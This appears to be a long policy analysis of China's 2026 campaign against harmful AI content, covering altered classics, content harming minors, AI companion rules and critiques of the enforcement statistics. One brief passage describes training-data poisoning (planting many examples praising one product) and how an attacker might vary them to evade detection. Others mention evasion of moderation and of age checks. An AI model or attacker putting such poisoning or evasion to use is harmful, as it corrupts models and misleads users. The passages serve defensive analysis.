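- The physician Hua Tuo treats Guan Yu's poisoned arm with a chainsaw.
- The monk and his disciples from *Journey to the West* become gangsters.
- The young women of *Dream of the Red Chamber* become prostitutes.
- An imperial consort from the palace drama *Empresses in the Palace* greets the empress politely and leaves on a motorcycle.

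The last of these contains no violence or sex, and its only fault seems to be that the consort would never have done it.

About 23,000 videos were reportedly removed by the end of the month. From February 1 the regulator made the action a permanent programme, with regular reports from the platforms. OECD's *AI-Generated Content on Chinese Platforms Causes Harm and Triggers Regulatory Crackdown*, an AI-written database entry, records that WeChat and Douyin removed thousands of videos that distorted classic literature, cartoon characters or the likenesses of celebrities.

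WeChat has published the most detailed series of notices. The twelfth, which a county media centre reposted as *“AI魔改”视频全部下架！彻底凉凉！* (2026), counts 2,247 altered videos for September. The repost's headline said that all altered videos were gone, but the monthly totals contradict this. WeChat's total for the year had passed 26,000 by October 9, according to Sun Weiguo's *名著不容短视频任意魔改* (2026). That is roughly 2,900 a month, so September was somewhat below average. Fewer people may have been posting such videos, or posters may have learned to get past the filters.

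The September total across the main platforms was nearly 13,000 videos but only thirty-odd accounts, or one account for every several hundred videos. In the CAC's February action on missing labels, the ratio was about one account for every 40 items. Platforms seem to respond to most altered classics by removing the video without penalizing its maker.

The broadcasting regulator's programme continued throughout the CAC's campaign. A video that WeChat removed in July could count towards both regulators' results, so adding their totals could count it twice. The November cases came after the CAC's four-month campaign ended. They included Tencent's action against altered versions of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Water Margin*, and action by Xiaohongshu and the video site iQiyi against clips from *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

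### The case for acting

Supporters of the crackdown worry most about children. A Shaanxi father surnamed Han told People's Daily Overseas Edition about his ten-year-old son, who likes history and looks up famous people on a tablet. When they talked about the warlord Cao Cao, the boy said he had seen Cao fire a Gatling gun at his rival Liu Bei. Han could tell what was fake because he had read the novel and watched the 1994 series. He said older spoofs were easy to spot because the cuts and swapped faces showed, but the new ones look natural.

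China Economic Weekly adds that many children now see Guan Yu or Lin Daiyu, the heroine of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, in a spoof before they read the book, and may keep that image when they read it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Han's son believed one absurd claim, and his father corrected it. Neither article cites a study of how long such mistakes last or whether the spoofs lead some children to the originals. OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on Harmful AI-Generated Video Content*, another AI-written entry, treats harm to "communities and cultural identity" as established, though it bases this on the videos' existence and not on any measured effect. Concern for children is also a stronger reason for an age limit or a clear label than for removing the videos for adults.

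Copyright law gives the crackdown a firmer legal basis. Zhu Ge, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that using original footage without permission infringes copyright however short the clip is, and that the owner does not have to show a financial loss. Fair use exceptions are narrow, and commercial remixes rarely qualify. An altered clip may also violate an actor's likeness rights if it uses the actor's fame to attract viewers or makes the character ugly.

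Even a creator with permission to adapt a work must respect the author's right to protect it from distortion. Zhu explained that this right does not expire, so an old work can still have legal protection after its economic copyright has ended. It is less clear who would sue over an eighteenth-century novel. Zhu suggested that public bodies may sometimes have to bring the claim, and said that the rules need more work.

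Platforms can be liable too. In December 2024 a court in Changsha ordered one to pay 800,000 yuan (about $110,000) because its AI editing service used clips from the drama *Joy of Life* without permission or safeguards.

Yu argues that altered classics crowd out better work, as bad money drives out good. The clips win attention with little effort, more people copy them, and creators of serious work lose the audience that would have paid for it. He also complains that the clips waste computing power. China Economic Weekly partly blames the platforms, whose algorithms reward the most shocking content. Platforms now make a similar argument about AI content in general. According to OECD's *Chinese Platforms Crack Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), WeChat, Douyin and Toutiao stepped up enforcement in the spring against AI material that replaces human creators.

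AI videos may well be crowding out human filmmakers, but the effect depends on quantity. Ten thousand reverent AI versions of *Journey to the West* would take as much attention from human filmmakers as ten thousand silly ones. Crowding out is therefore a better argument for limiting bulk posting or changing the algorithms than for a rule about characters and values.

### The case against

People retold and changed these stories long before AI. One internet user quoted in China Economic Weekly pointed out that *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Water Margin* circulated as popular stories long before they became books, and asked whether AI remakes might continue that tradition. The magazine disagrees, arguing that real adaptations respect the original's spirit. It praises the 1987 television version of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, whose makers spent years on the script.

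That reply works only if people agree on what the spirit is. The essay in People's Daily Overseas Edition describes *Journey to the West* as a celebration of rebellion. On that reading, a clip in which the Monkey King abandons the pilgrimage and rides off on a motorcycle might be quite faithful, but a reader who thinks the novel is about learning discipline would see it as an insult.

The notice poses a more basic problem for parody, because much of parody's humour comes from making familiar characters behave out of character, and the notice forbids "subverting important characters". Yu's distinction offers little protection, since a parody can be accused of empty values if it has no message or of wrong values if its message is unwelcome.

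Copyright law doesn't solve this problem, because it prohibits different videos from those the notice targets. People's Daily Overseas Edition praises fans of traditional dress who used AI to give the characters of an old *Three Kingdoms* series more accurate armour. On Zhu's account, these fans probably infringed copyright unless they had permission to use the footage. Someone who generates a gangster monk without using existing footage or an actor's face is less likely to infringe copyright but much more likely to violate the notice. Zhu sees no essential difference between AI alterations and older adaptations or remakes. In her view, what matters is whether the person using the tool violates someone's rights or public order.

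The state press has warned against enforcing the campaign too broadly. The headline of the essay in People's Daily Overseas Edition rejects 一刀切, "one cut of the knife", the usual Chinese phrase for a blanket ban, and the accompanying report says the January action did not condemn all AI remakes. The essay and the report both give examples of good ones, including a video in which the Monkey King and several of the novel's demons sing rock songs in a recording studio. Sun asks platforms to leave borderline works to human judgment and to avoid harming ordinary creative work. He would prefer that they look beyond single videos to misleading titles, reposts, linked accounts and recommendations.

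These are sensible warnings, but they don't bind anyone. The essay offers only a belief about the regulator's purpose. Under the notice, platforms can be penalized for violations but not for removing too much, so a cautious platform will probably delete a doubtful video. Licensing may offer creators more security. The streaming service Mango TV has opened some of its own material and official tools to makers of AI short dramas. Creators in such a scheme have permission to use the footage, although the rules on values still apply.

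### Three hypothetical works

In a well-known scene from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the frail young poet Lin Daiyu buries fallen petals and weeps over them. Suppose an animator makes a comic version with newly generated faces and a clear AI label, in which a gardener scatters the petals with a leaf blower and Daiyu mocks him with a sarcastic remark. The leaf blower alone shouldn't be a violation, given the success of *翻山*. The sarcasm is also in character, since Daiyu has a sharp tongue in the novel. The animator has a good case, at least with a moderator who knows the book, but one who remembers only the weeping may think the sarcasm changes her character.

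An animator who shows Daiyu putting on boxing gloves and knocking down her beloved cousin Baoyu should expect the video to be removed, because it closely resembles one that People's Daily Overseas Edition used to illustrate the problem. A version that makes her a prostitute is a clear case, because it both overturns her character and adds vulgar content. The animator can't learn much from the November removals, since the published cases do not describe what happened in the *Dream of the Red Chamber* clips.

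Suppose a retired teacher uses AI to make a forty-minute video on salt taxes in the Song dynasty. The voice is flat and the pictures repeat, but she has checked every date. The video doesn't meet Willison's definition of slop, because she has reviewed it, though many viewers would call it that. It also fits "digital swill" poorly, because its logic is sound and it distorts nothing. A hostile moderator could say that a list of tax rates has "empty values", but that reading would also rule out most textbooks.

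Her main risk is the images. If the image tool gives Song officials the shaved foreheads and long braids of the Qing dynasty, which began more than three centuries after the Song ended, viewers can still learn something false from a video with an accurate script. If she uses the software to make 300 near-identical videos, one for each prefecture, she comes closer to what the point on water armies covers, even if the videos are accurate.

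**A well-made film with an unorthodox view.** A director uses AI to make a careful film about Cao Cao, the villain in the story of Han's son. *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* mostly portrays him as a cruel schemer. The director relies on a third-century official history that treats him as an exceptionally able ruler, and she presents Liu Bei, the novel's hero, as the lesser man. She can reasonably claim to have improved her viewers' understanding of history, but she has also reversed the novel's portrayal of two of its most important characters. The notice protects both historical figures and classic literature, and has no rule for films that can be faithful to only one of them.

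She could argue that the film isn't "low-grade", the word in Xinhua's English description of digital swill. That may help with the second half of the point but not the first, since a distorted classic can be well made. A respectful film about Cao Cao would probably survive, because historians have defended him for a long time and no current policy depends on his reputation. If she used the same methods and care to argue that a celebrated revolutionary commander had wasted his soldiers' lives, her subject would be one that the broadcasting regulator names for special protection. Good sources might not save that film, and its quality could count against it if more people found it convincing.

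## Content that harms minors

The fifth point of phase two covers AI content that depicts children, such as videos that mock them or show them pregnant or fighting. This content can do harm even if no child sees it. The point also covers content made for children, such as violent videos with cartoon characters or dolls, which may not show any children and is harmful depending on who is watching. A third risk, AI characters that talk with children, is mostly covered by separate rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, in the middle of the campaign.

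### Children in the picture

The wording in GMT8 Press's translation does not require that the content depict a real child. An AI video that humiliates a boy, made by his classmates, has an obvious victim, but an AI-generated depiction of a fictional pregnant ten-year-old has none, so the case for removing it has to rest on its effect on viewers, including how they come to see children.

Some uploaders try to exploit this difference. People's Daily's *未成年人上网，警惕这些新问题* (2026) describes a provocative dance video of a child, with small, transparent text in one corner stating that the video is AI-generated and no minors appear. The disclaimer might answer a complaint about the treatment of child performers, but the CAC also covers synthetic children. Text that small and faint may also breach the labelling standard.

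In the article's other AI example, an account generated a video of a barefoot child kneeling outside a hospital, with a sign about acute leukaemia and a plea to scan a payment code. The account was deceiving adults to win followers, so the example fits better under false information than under content that harms minors.

Si Qin, a legal scholar quoted in the article, says moderators struggle because sexualised content about children often consists of adult clothes and poses, which are hard to classify as pornography, and because a short drama can look harmless in each episode but be a problem as a whole series. Since March 1, 2026, classification rules from the CAC and seven other agencies have listed kinds of content that may affect minors, including vulgar adult innuendo. The list helps, but moderators still have to decide when a pose becomes innuendo. The penalties are also weak, since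 platforms mostly delete the content or restrict the account, and official fines are often far below the profits.

A charity might make an AI film against school bullying in which three girls beat a fourth. One advantage of using AI is that no child actor has to play the victim. The notice refers to scenes unsuited to a child's age and to the spread of improper values, and the film condemns the bullying it shows. But in the September statement that Xinhua published, the CAC described such cases only as content that did not match the children's age. A moderator who follows that description has less reason to allow the film.

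### Toxic animations

The notice does not formally define 毒动画 ("toxic animations"). The CAC came closest to a definition in a separate notice of July 20, 2026, which describes using AI to spoof classic cartoon characters and "deliberately amplify" violent and frightening elements. The September statement also mentions 邪典 videos. GMT8 Press translates 邪典 as "heresy", but it is the Chinese term for cult films and now also means disturbing videos that use children's characters.

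These videos reach children partly because they look educational. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, told state radio in *整治AI毒动画、炒作网红儿童等乱象* (2026) that their makers label them as early learning to reassure parents and use familiar characters to attract children. Recommendation algorithms then deliver the videos to their intended audience. Zhang Huihui adds in a Guangming Daily commentary, *规范AI动画生产，护佑儿童健康成长* (2026), that some makers open with harmless pictures to get past moderation and hide the harmful part in the middle. A parent or filter that checks only the opening will miss it.

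In July, Douyin announced action against 23,400 items and 1,300 accounts that had posed as early education or children's animation, according to Zhang Caole's *莫让AI魔改动画成“数字毒饵”* (2026). That is one account for every 18 items. In September, the main platforms acted against one account for every several hundred altered classics they removed. The platforms and periods differ, but Douyin seems much more willing to penalise creators when the audience is small children.

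Neither Wu nor Zhang Huihui cites a study of the videos' effects on children. The case for caution is still stronger than it is for altered classics, because a four-year-old cannot recognise a spoof of a character she thinks is real. Zhang also blames a shortage of good alternatives, noting that only about 5.4% of the Chinese online dramas and films licensed in 2025 had youth themes. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because a drama about teenagers is no substitute for a toddler's cartoon, and children can watch old cartoons as well as new ones.

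### Two campaigns in one summer

OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors*, an AI-written database entry, describes a four-month campaign against toxic animations, bad AI personas and harmful recommendations. The CAC announced this campaign, "Clear and Bright: Online Protection of Minors", on July 20, separately from the April 30 campaign. It has its own two stages, and most of its targets have little to do with AI.

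China Daily's *Nationwide campaign launched to bolster online protection of minors* (2026) lists harms including suffocation challenges, underwear "product testers", paid harassment and harmful functions on children's smartwatches. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to tackle online risks facing minors* (2026) lists both spoofed cartoon characters and scams under the campaign's first stage.

The two campaigns overlapped for about six weeks, and both covered toxic animations, so platforms may have counted some removals under both. Douyin's figures cannot come from the July campaign, because Zhang Caole was already discussing them on July 12.

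As part of the AI campaign, Shanghai's cyberspace office told platforms including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Alibaba's chatbot Qwen to strengthen the protection of minors during the summer school holiday, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). Xiaohongshu and Bilibili mainly have to control what users upload, while Alibaba has to control what Qwen generates for children.

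### AI characters

The rules on human-like AI services apply to AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the rules (2026), by a Tokyo law firm, gives the full text, including these provisions:

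| Subject | What a provider must do |
|---|---|
| Relationships | Never offer a minor a virtual relative, virtual partner or other virtual intimate relationship |
| Consent | Get a guardian's consent before offering any other human-like service to a child under 14, and before processing the child's personal information |
| Content | Generate nothing for minors that may lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, have extreme mood swings or pick up bad habits |
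| Dependence (all ages) | Not flatter users into emotional dependence that damages their real relationships; remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use |
| Minors' mode | Offer regular reminders of reality and limits on time |
| Guardian controls | Let guardians receive risk alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending |
| Age | Collect users' ages, take "effective measures" to identify minors, switch them to minors' mode or take other prescribed measures, and offer an appeal |
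| Emergencies (all ages) | Intervene if a user's life or health is clearly at risk, and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

Under the text of the rules, the two-hour reminder applies to all users, and those who seem dependent also get a warning that they are talking to AI. Two English summaries, Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), limit the reminder to users who seem dependent. The reminder is a loose limit for a child, who could chat for an hour and fifty minutes every night without seeing one. The minors' mode must offer tighter limits, but the rules do not set a number.

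If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces an order to stop the service and a possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. For a large company, the fine would be trivial compared with losing the service.

The ban on intimate relationships clearly covers a virtual boyfriend, but it may or may not cover a virtual best friend. For example, a twelve-year-old might have an AI maths tutor called Big Sister Chen that remembers that she quarrelled with a friend yesterday and asks how she is feeling. A tutor that only explains fractions is exempt, but this one may not be, because the conversations about friends could count as continuing emotional interaction and the name suggests a relative. The tutor's maker could probably solve the problem by changing the name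 and keeping the conversation to maths, though the girl might then use it less.

Large companies mostly withdrew their companion features. Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on June 30, according to Sixth Tone. DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* (2026) reported that Alibaba would close Qwen's humanlike characters on July 10 and its other custom agents on July 15, the day ByteDance would switch off Doubao's. These features had also let users build named tutors, some of which the rules would have allowed. Adults also lost their characters, although the ban on virtual partners protects only minors.

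ByteDance still stayed in the business. It gave Doubao users three months to move their data to a sister app, Catbox (Maoxiang in Chinese), which the CAC had punished in April over labels. Keeping the characters in one specialised app probably makes it easier to check ages and apply the other rules.

Regulators had acted against such characters before the rules existed. In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an AI chat app, over suggestive content that harmed minors. The four platforms the CAC criticised in September for pornographic characters also hosted other material harmful to minors. The CAC listed the platforms under rule-breaking products, not under harm to minors, and did not say whether any children had used them.

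### Telling a child from an adult

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that companies would find it "extremely difficult" to put the draft's provisions, including the minors' mode, into practice. The final rules let providers choose how to identify minors, whether by asking for an age, checking an identity document or face, or inferring an age from behaviour.

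Children can get around all three. They can lie about their age or borrow a parent's account. The CAC's July notice mentions sellers who use AI face-swapping to help minors defeat face checks. Zhang Huihui points out that children can also watch video apps without logging in, which makes the minors' mode much less effective.

Software that infers age will misclassify some minors and some adults. On a hypothetical service with ten million users, one million of them minors, software that classifies 95% of each group correctly would miss 50,000 minors and wrongly flag 450,000 adults. Those adults would make up about a third of all flagged accounts. Stricter settings would catch more minors but also restrict more adults.

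Wu proposes making minors' mode the default and applying stricter recommendation standards to accounts that seem to belong to children. This default would protect children whose parents never change the settings, but adults would have to prove their age to turn it off.

Shared accounts are harder still. If a mother watches crime dramas at night and her son watches cartoons on the same phone at breakfast, no single age is right for the account. Zhang therefore wants platforms to block toxic animations on every account. This is reasonable for violence disguised as early education, since few adults want to watch it. A block on every account would not work for AI partners, because adults may lawfully have them.

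### What the checks cost

Sixth Tone reported that after the rules took effect, several chatbots that had gained users from Doubao and Qwen began to require identity verification. Adults who want to talk to an AI companion then have to identify themselves so that the company can exclude children. This reduces privacy less in China than in countries where people can open accounts anonymously, because the deep synthesis rules already require identity checks. But conversations with a companion are unusually sensitive.

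Xin Yanyan, a researcher at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, explains in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that people treat these chatbots as ideal confidants and tell them their innermost thoughts. If a company stores those thoughts with a verified identity, a leak could do much more damage. The risk would be lower if a trusted third party confirmed that a user is over 18 without passing on the user's name. The rules require companies to protect privacy when they check ages but do not require a particular method.

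Guardian controls can also expose a child to an abusive guardian. If a fifteen-year-old tells an AI character that her father hits her and that she wants to die, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact. If her father is listed as both, the provider alerts the person she fears. The rules let the provider choose which one to contact, but this helps only if she was able to name someone else. Xin leaves open how to balance users' autonomy with their protection.

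Age is also an imperfect measure of vulnerability. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the rules for using a single criterion to define vulnerable groups and propose adding mental state. For example, a depressed nineteen-year-old may need more protection than a contented seventeen-year-old. But to identify the nineteen-year-old as vulnerable, the company would have to assess his mental health, which is more intrusive than checking his age.

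### Violence in old stories

Nezha is a boy hero of Chinese legend. In the 1979 cartoon *Nezha Conquers the Dragon King*, he kills a dragon prince and later cuts his own throat to save his town. Many Chinese parents grew up with the film, and the CAC seems unlikely to call it toxic. Under the July notice's description, an AI remake that kept the throat-cutting scene at the same length would seem acceptable because it wouldn't amplify the violence, but one that showed the act ten times in close-up would not.

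But a traditional tale has no single original version. In the Ming dynasty novel *Investiture of the Gods*, Nezha cuts off his arm and opens his own belly. An AI cartoon that follows the novel would be more violent than the film. Its maker could show that she had added no violence to the story, but the cartoon might still terrify a four-year-old.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which Zhang Huihui cites, forbid pushing content to minors if it might lead them to imitate unsafe acts. A platform could therefore leave such a cartoon out of young children's recommendations without deleting it, so that adults and older children could still find it by searching. To do this, the platform would need to know roughly how old each viewer is.

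The July campaign's second stage makes deletion more likely because it requires platforms to review classic children's animation more strictly. Software that detects blood and blades would flag the 1979 film as readily as an AI copy, unless the platform keeps a list of exempt originals.

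## How the campaign was enforced and what its figures show

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) names the problems but makes few decisions about individual posts itself. Its order passes through a provincial office to the platform company, whose staff and software decide, for example, whether to delete a 1979 cartoon or only stop recommending it to toddlers.

### How an order reaches a platform

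Shanghai's part of the campaign is the easiest to follow, because its cyberspace office announced what it was doing at several stages:

1. On April 30 the CAC announced the campaign and listed the fourteen problems.
2. By June 5 the Shanghai office had announced a local version. It kept the CAC's two phases and four-month length, and threatened to punish accounts, influencer agencies (MCNs) and platforms.
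3. Platforms based in the city checked their own services, removed content and penalised accounts.
4. In late June the office moved on to phase two, and several large platforms published notices about their enforcement.
5. On July 28 the office announced that platforms had removed 1.74 million items and penalised 4,200 accounts in this phase, as MLex reported.
6. On September 2 the CAC published national totals.

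The office supervises companies, wherever their users live. If a student in Sichuan posts about a made-up flood on Xiaohongshu, which is based in Shanghai, the post's removal counts towards Shanghai's total. The CAC presumably adds up numbers that platforms and local offices send it. It mentions no outside audit in its July and September statements.

The CAC also praised particular offices in both statements, which Xinhua published in full. The table shows the measures it chose to mention.

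| Office | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Combined platforms' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips; took down some AI apps and accounts | Had platforms improve their review to catch new variants of banned content |
| Shanghai | Set different requirements for different types of platform; had them improve their reporting channels and publish notices | Pressed platforms to check themselves; issued an information pack on AI risks for the public |
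| Zhejiang | Ordered fixes to filters, training data and defences against data poisoning | Gave major platforms individual compliance advice; acted against AI apps with serious problems |
| Jiangsu | Opened its own window for reports | No measure mentioned |
| Guangdong | Coordinated several local departments; used technical patrols, human review, site visits and summonses | Held a meeting with major platforms; followed up violations app by app |

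Zhejiang, the home of Alibaba, acted partly as a consultant. Its phase-one measures included frequent regression tests, in which a developer reruns old test questions after each change to a model to check that fixed problems have not returned. These tests suit AI models well because training a model to refuse one kind of request can change its answers to others. Guangdong's approach was closer to ordinary policing, but the CAC did not name the departments that worked together there, so it is unclear whether they included the police.

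### What companies did

In phase one, the companies the CAC praised mostly improved their detection. Alibaba worked on keyword filters and matching "digital fingerprints", short codes that software calculates from a file to recognise copies of it. Fingerprinting works well against reposts of a known video but poorly against new videos on the same theme, which anyone with an AI video generator can make in minutes.

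MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software, which tricks people into giving away their passwords. DeepSeek added software that looks for anomalies in training data as the company collects and prepares it. If someone plants a thousand examples that all praise the same air purifier, the cluster may stand out. A patient attacker could vary the wording and spread the examples out, and it is not known how well DeepSeek's software detects such attacks.

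The emphasis changed in phase two, when the CAC named ten platforms that had improved their multimodal models, which examine text, pictures and sound together. The ten included Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and the shopping site Taobao. The platforms also added to their collections of known violations, and at least one launched a system for checking faces in real time. According to Xinhua, the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training material and answers.

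Three other phone makers, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo, were named alongside Huawei for vetting apps more strictly in their stores. The stores also rechecked apps they already listed. This is sensible because a developer can submit a harmless app and later switch it to an unregistered model.

Platforms published 46 notices about their enforcement during phase two. Such notices can include useful data, such as WeChat's monthly counts of altered classics. In its own account, the CAC describes the companies' work with verbs such as "improve", "strengthen" and "expand", but gives no error rates or before-and-after test results. Its list could include both a company that had bought an excellent new detection system and one that had made a small update to an old one.

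### Reports from the public

The CAC's reporting centre opened a special section for AI complaints in June, more than a month into the campaign. Xinhua published the details on June 12. People can complain by telephone (12377), on a website, in an app or through the centre's Weibo and WeChat accounts. The section accepts complaints about the notice's fourteen problems, listed in the same order.

That helps officials sort reports but makes the form harder for everyone else to use. Most people can recognise a fake news video or a sexual chatbot, but few can tell whether a developer has filed its model, and hardly anyone outside the company knows what is in the training data. Useful reports under those headings would have to come from employees, researchers or competitors, and competitors have a reason to exaggerate.

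Reports from the public could have served as a rough check on the platforms, which have little interest in announcing violations they missed. For this, the CAC would need to publish how many reports it received, how many proved correct and which companies they concerned. It gave no such figures in July or September, so public reports could account for a large share of the totals or almost none.

### Penalties and who bears them

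The notice threatens several groups with punishment, and the penalties depend on the role a person or company played. Most of the penalties below come from the campaign itself, but the entry for platforms draws on the CAC's action against three ByteDance services two days before the campaign began.

| Who | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Account holder | The platform deletes posts, limits their reach, or suspends or closes the account; the police can act separately if the post broke the law |
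| Influencer agency (MCN) | The CAC threatens penalties without specifying them |
| Operator of an AI app or service | An order to correct the problem; for those who refuse, a warning, a fine, removal from app stores or closure |
| Platform | A summons, an order to correct, a warning, penalties for the staff responsible |
| Seller of banned AI tools or courses | Removal of the goods from sale |
| Publisher of an open dataset | Removal of the dataset |

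Most of the penalties that the CAC counts are against account holders. It gives no totals for fines, punished platforms or punished agencies. The lack of a figure for agencies is a little surprising, because the CAC singled them out beforehand and one agency can manage hundreds of accounts.

Shanghai figures from the 2025 campaign suggest that formal action against companies is rare compared with removals. TechNode reported that the city's platforms removed more than 820,000 posts and penalised over 1,400 accounts, while three services faced action for failing to meet registration requirements. The penalties for those three may have been severe. Even without a fine, a company can lose a good deal of money because it has to pay for moderators and software and loses traffic from the content it deletes.

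The CAC's stock phrase for its September examples is "according to law and agreement", where "agreement" means the platform's user contract. If a platform closes an account under that contract, the owner's dispute is initially with the company, even if the company acted because a regulator told it to search for such content.

### The totals

The CAC published results for phase one on July 6 and for phase two on September 2. It had also published results for phase one of the similar 2025 campaign. Xinhua reported those in *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*. All the figures are minimums, such as "over 3,500", and the growth and ratios in the table are calculated from them.

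| | 2025, phase one | 2026, phase one | Growth between the two | 2026, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of results | June 20, 2025 | July 6, 2026 | | September 2, 2026 |
| AI products dealt with | 3,500 | 14,000 | 4 times | 2,400 websites, apps and similar |
| Items removed | 960,000 | 6 million | 6.3 times | 5.61 million |
| Accounts dealt with | 3,700 | 26,000 | 7 times | 49,000 |
| Goods removed from sale | Not given | 1,300 | | Not given |
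| Open datasets removed | Not given | 9 | | Not given |
| Items per account | About 260 | About 230 | | About 114 |

The September figures must cover phase two alone, because the 5.61 million items they report are fewer than the 6 million the CAC had already counted by July. This is easy to miss because the CAC calls the figures cumulative in Xinhua's Chinese text, and the English report presents them as results of the campaign without mentioning phases. The two phases together come to about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts, if nothing appears in both.

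Part of the growth in removals since 2025 comes from a longer phase. If each phase-one count began on April 30 and ended when the CAC published it, the 2025 count covered 51 days and the 2026 count covered 67. On that assumption, removals rose from about 19,000 a day to about 90,000, roughly a fivefold increase, while total removals rose about sixfold.

There was also much more AI to police. The number of filed generative AI services more than doubled during 2025, and existing services became better at making video. The detailed labelling rules, which took effect after the spring of 2025, gave platforms another reason to act. These factors probably do not explain all of the growth. The rest could come from stricter enforcement, better detection or more generous counting, and the totals do not show how much each contributed.

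The number of items removed per penalised account fell between the first two phases of the 2026 campaign, as phase two produced slightly fewer removals but almost twice as many penalised accounts. This fits the plan, since phase two targeted people who publish content, while phase one targeted the companies behind the tools. Many of the removed items came from accounts that kept running, as with the altered classics, so the ratio doesn't mean that an average penalised account had posted 114 banned items.

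English reports often describe the action taken against accounts more strongly than the Chinese does. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that 26,000 accounts were "shut down" in phase one, but the CAC's verb was 处置, "dealt with", which could include a temporary ban on posting. A year earlier, Xinhua's English report similarly described 3,700 accounts as "shut down", while Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, described them as "handled". In September 2026 the CAC switched to 查处, roughly "investigated and punished". It may have applied a stricter test to accounts in phase two, or the official who drafted the text may have preferred the word.

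MLex's headline has a similar problem, because an AI product that the CAC has "dealt with" may have come back after its operator registered it or added a label.

In phase one, the CAC counted websites, apps and AI agents together as "products", though they differ greatly in size. Many of the agents are characters or assistants that a user creates on someone else's platform by writing a name and a short description, and one user can quickly make dozens. Shanghai took down about 2,700 agents in 2025, when the national total for all products was just over 3,500. If the two counts used the same rules, Shanghai's agents made up about three quarters of the total. The 14,000 products counted in 2026 therefore probably include many chatbot characters and relatively few companies.

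This could also explain the drop to 2,400 in phase two. For that phase, the CAC referred to "websites, apps and so on" and did not list agents. The lower figure may cover a narrower group, so it is weak evidence that illegal AI services had become scarcer.

### Shanghai beside the national total

Shanghai's figures allow a rough test of how consistent the counting is, since they should be a plausible fraction of the national ones.

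| | Shanghai | National | Shanghai's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, items | 820,000 | 960,000 | 85% |
| 2025, accounts | 1,400 | 3,700 | 38% |
| 2026 phase two, items | 1.74 million | 5.61 million | 31% |
| 2026 phase two, accounts | 4,200 | 49,000 | 9% |

Shanghai's 85% share of the items removed in 2025 is hard to believe. Its office oversees some large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD, but other offices oversee Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and WeChat. If the share were right, those four platforms and every other site outside Shanghai's jurisdiction would have removed only 140,000 items between them. Shanghai may have published its figure later than the CAC did, or counted things that other offices left out.

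The 2026 share looks more reasonable, but Shanghai's count ended on July 28, five weeks before the national one. By then Shanghai had been working on phase two for about five weeks, so at the same pace it would have reached roughly 3.5 million items by September 2, over 60% of the national total. The pace may have slowed once platforms had cleared the backlog, in which case the true share is between the unadjusted figure and this estimate.

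Shanghai also removed about 410 items for each account it penalised, compared with 114 nationally. Its platforms might be more lenient towards users, or they might count each comment, picture and chatbot reply as a separate item where another company would count the whole post once. The CAC did not define "item" in either year's results.

The categories also differ slightly. Shanghai counted "illegal and harmful" information, while the CAC counted "illegal and rule-breaking" information, so a tasteless but lawful video may be included in Shanghai's total but not in the national one.

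### What the counts leave out

The national total of removed AI videos measures how much platforms took down, but shows very little about how much banned content is left. If two platforms each removed a million videos, they would add the same amount to the total, even if one started with 1.1 million banned videos and had 100,000 left while the other started with ten million and had nine million left.

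Judging that would require knowing how much there was. The nearest available figure is the 220 million items that carried platforms' AI notices by February 2026. The phase-two removals equal about 2.5% of that number, but the two groups overlap only partly, because people who post banned AI content often hide its origin and most of the labelled items were presumably harmless.

The total also includes mistaken removals. Deleting a true report of a bus crash adds one to it, just as deleting a fake report does. The CAC could estimate the error rate by having different people review a random sample of removed items. It could also publish how many users appealed and how many won. Without either number, readers can't tell whether an increase from 960,000 items to 6 million reflects a large improvement in detection or a moderate one together with several hundred thousand mistakes.

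The totals may also count some items more than once:

- If 300 accounts repost one fake earthquake video, a platform may record 300 removals.
- If a user uploads a deleted clip again with a different border, the second removal counts as well, so people who evade the filters push the total up.
- An altered classic can appear in the broadcasting regulator's figures and in the CAC's, and a toxic animation in the figures for two of the CAC's campaigns.
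- Shanghai started phase two in late June, before the CAC published the results of phase one, so an item from those days could belong to either phase or both.

The CAC also does not weight items by the harm they did. A fake medical advert seen by three million pensioners counts as much as a clip seen by three people. Views before removal would be a much better guide to harm, and platforms already record them. The time between upload and removal would also help, since most of the damage from a fake disaster report happens in the first hours.

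Removals are also a poor measure of success because the number can rise or fall when things get better. The total would fall if the campaign frightened people out of posting fake news, since platforms would have less to remove, but a diligent platform would report record removals if the campaign failed and the fakes doubled. Police statistics on arrests have the same weakness. Applying the same test to a random sample of several thousand new posts every month, including the months before and after the campaign, would avoid this problem. The platforms hold all the posts, so the cost would be small compared with what they already spend on moderation.

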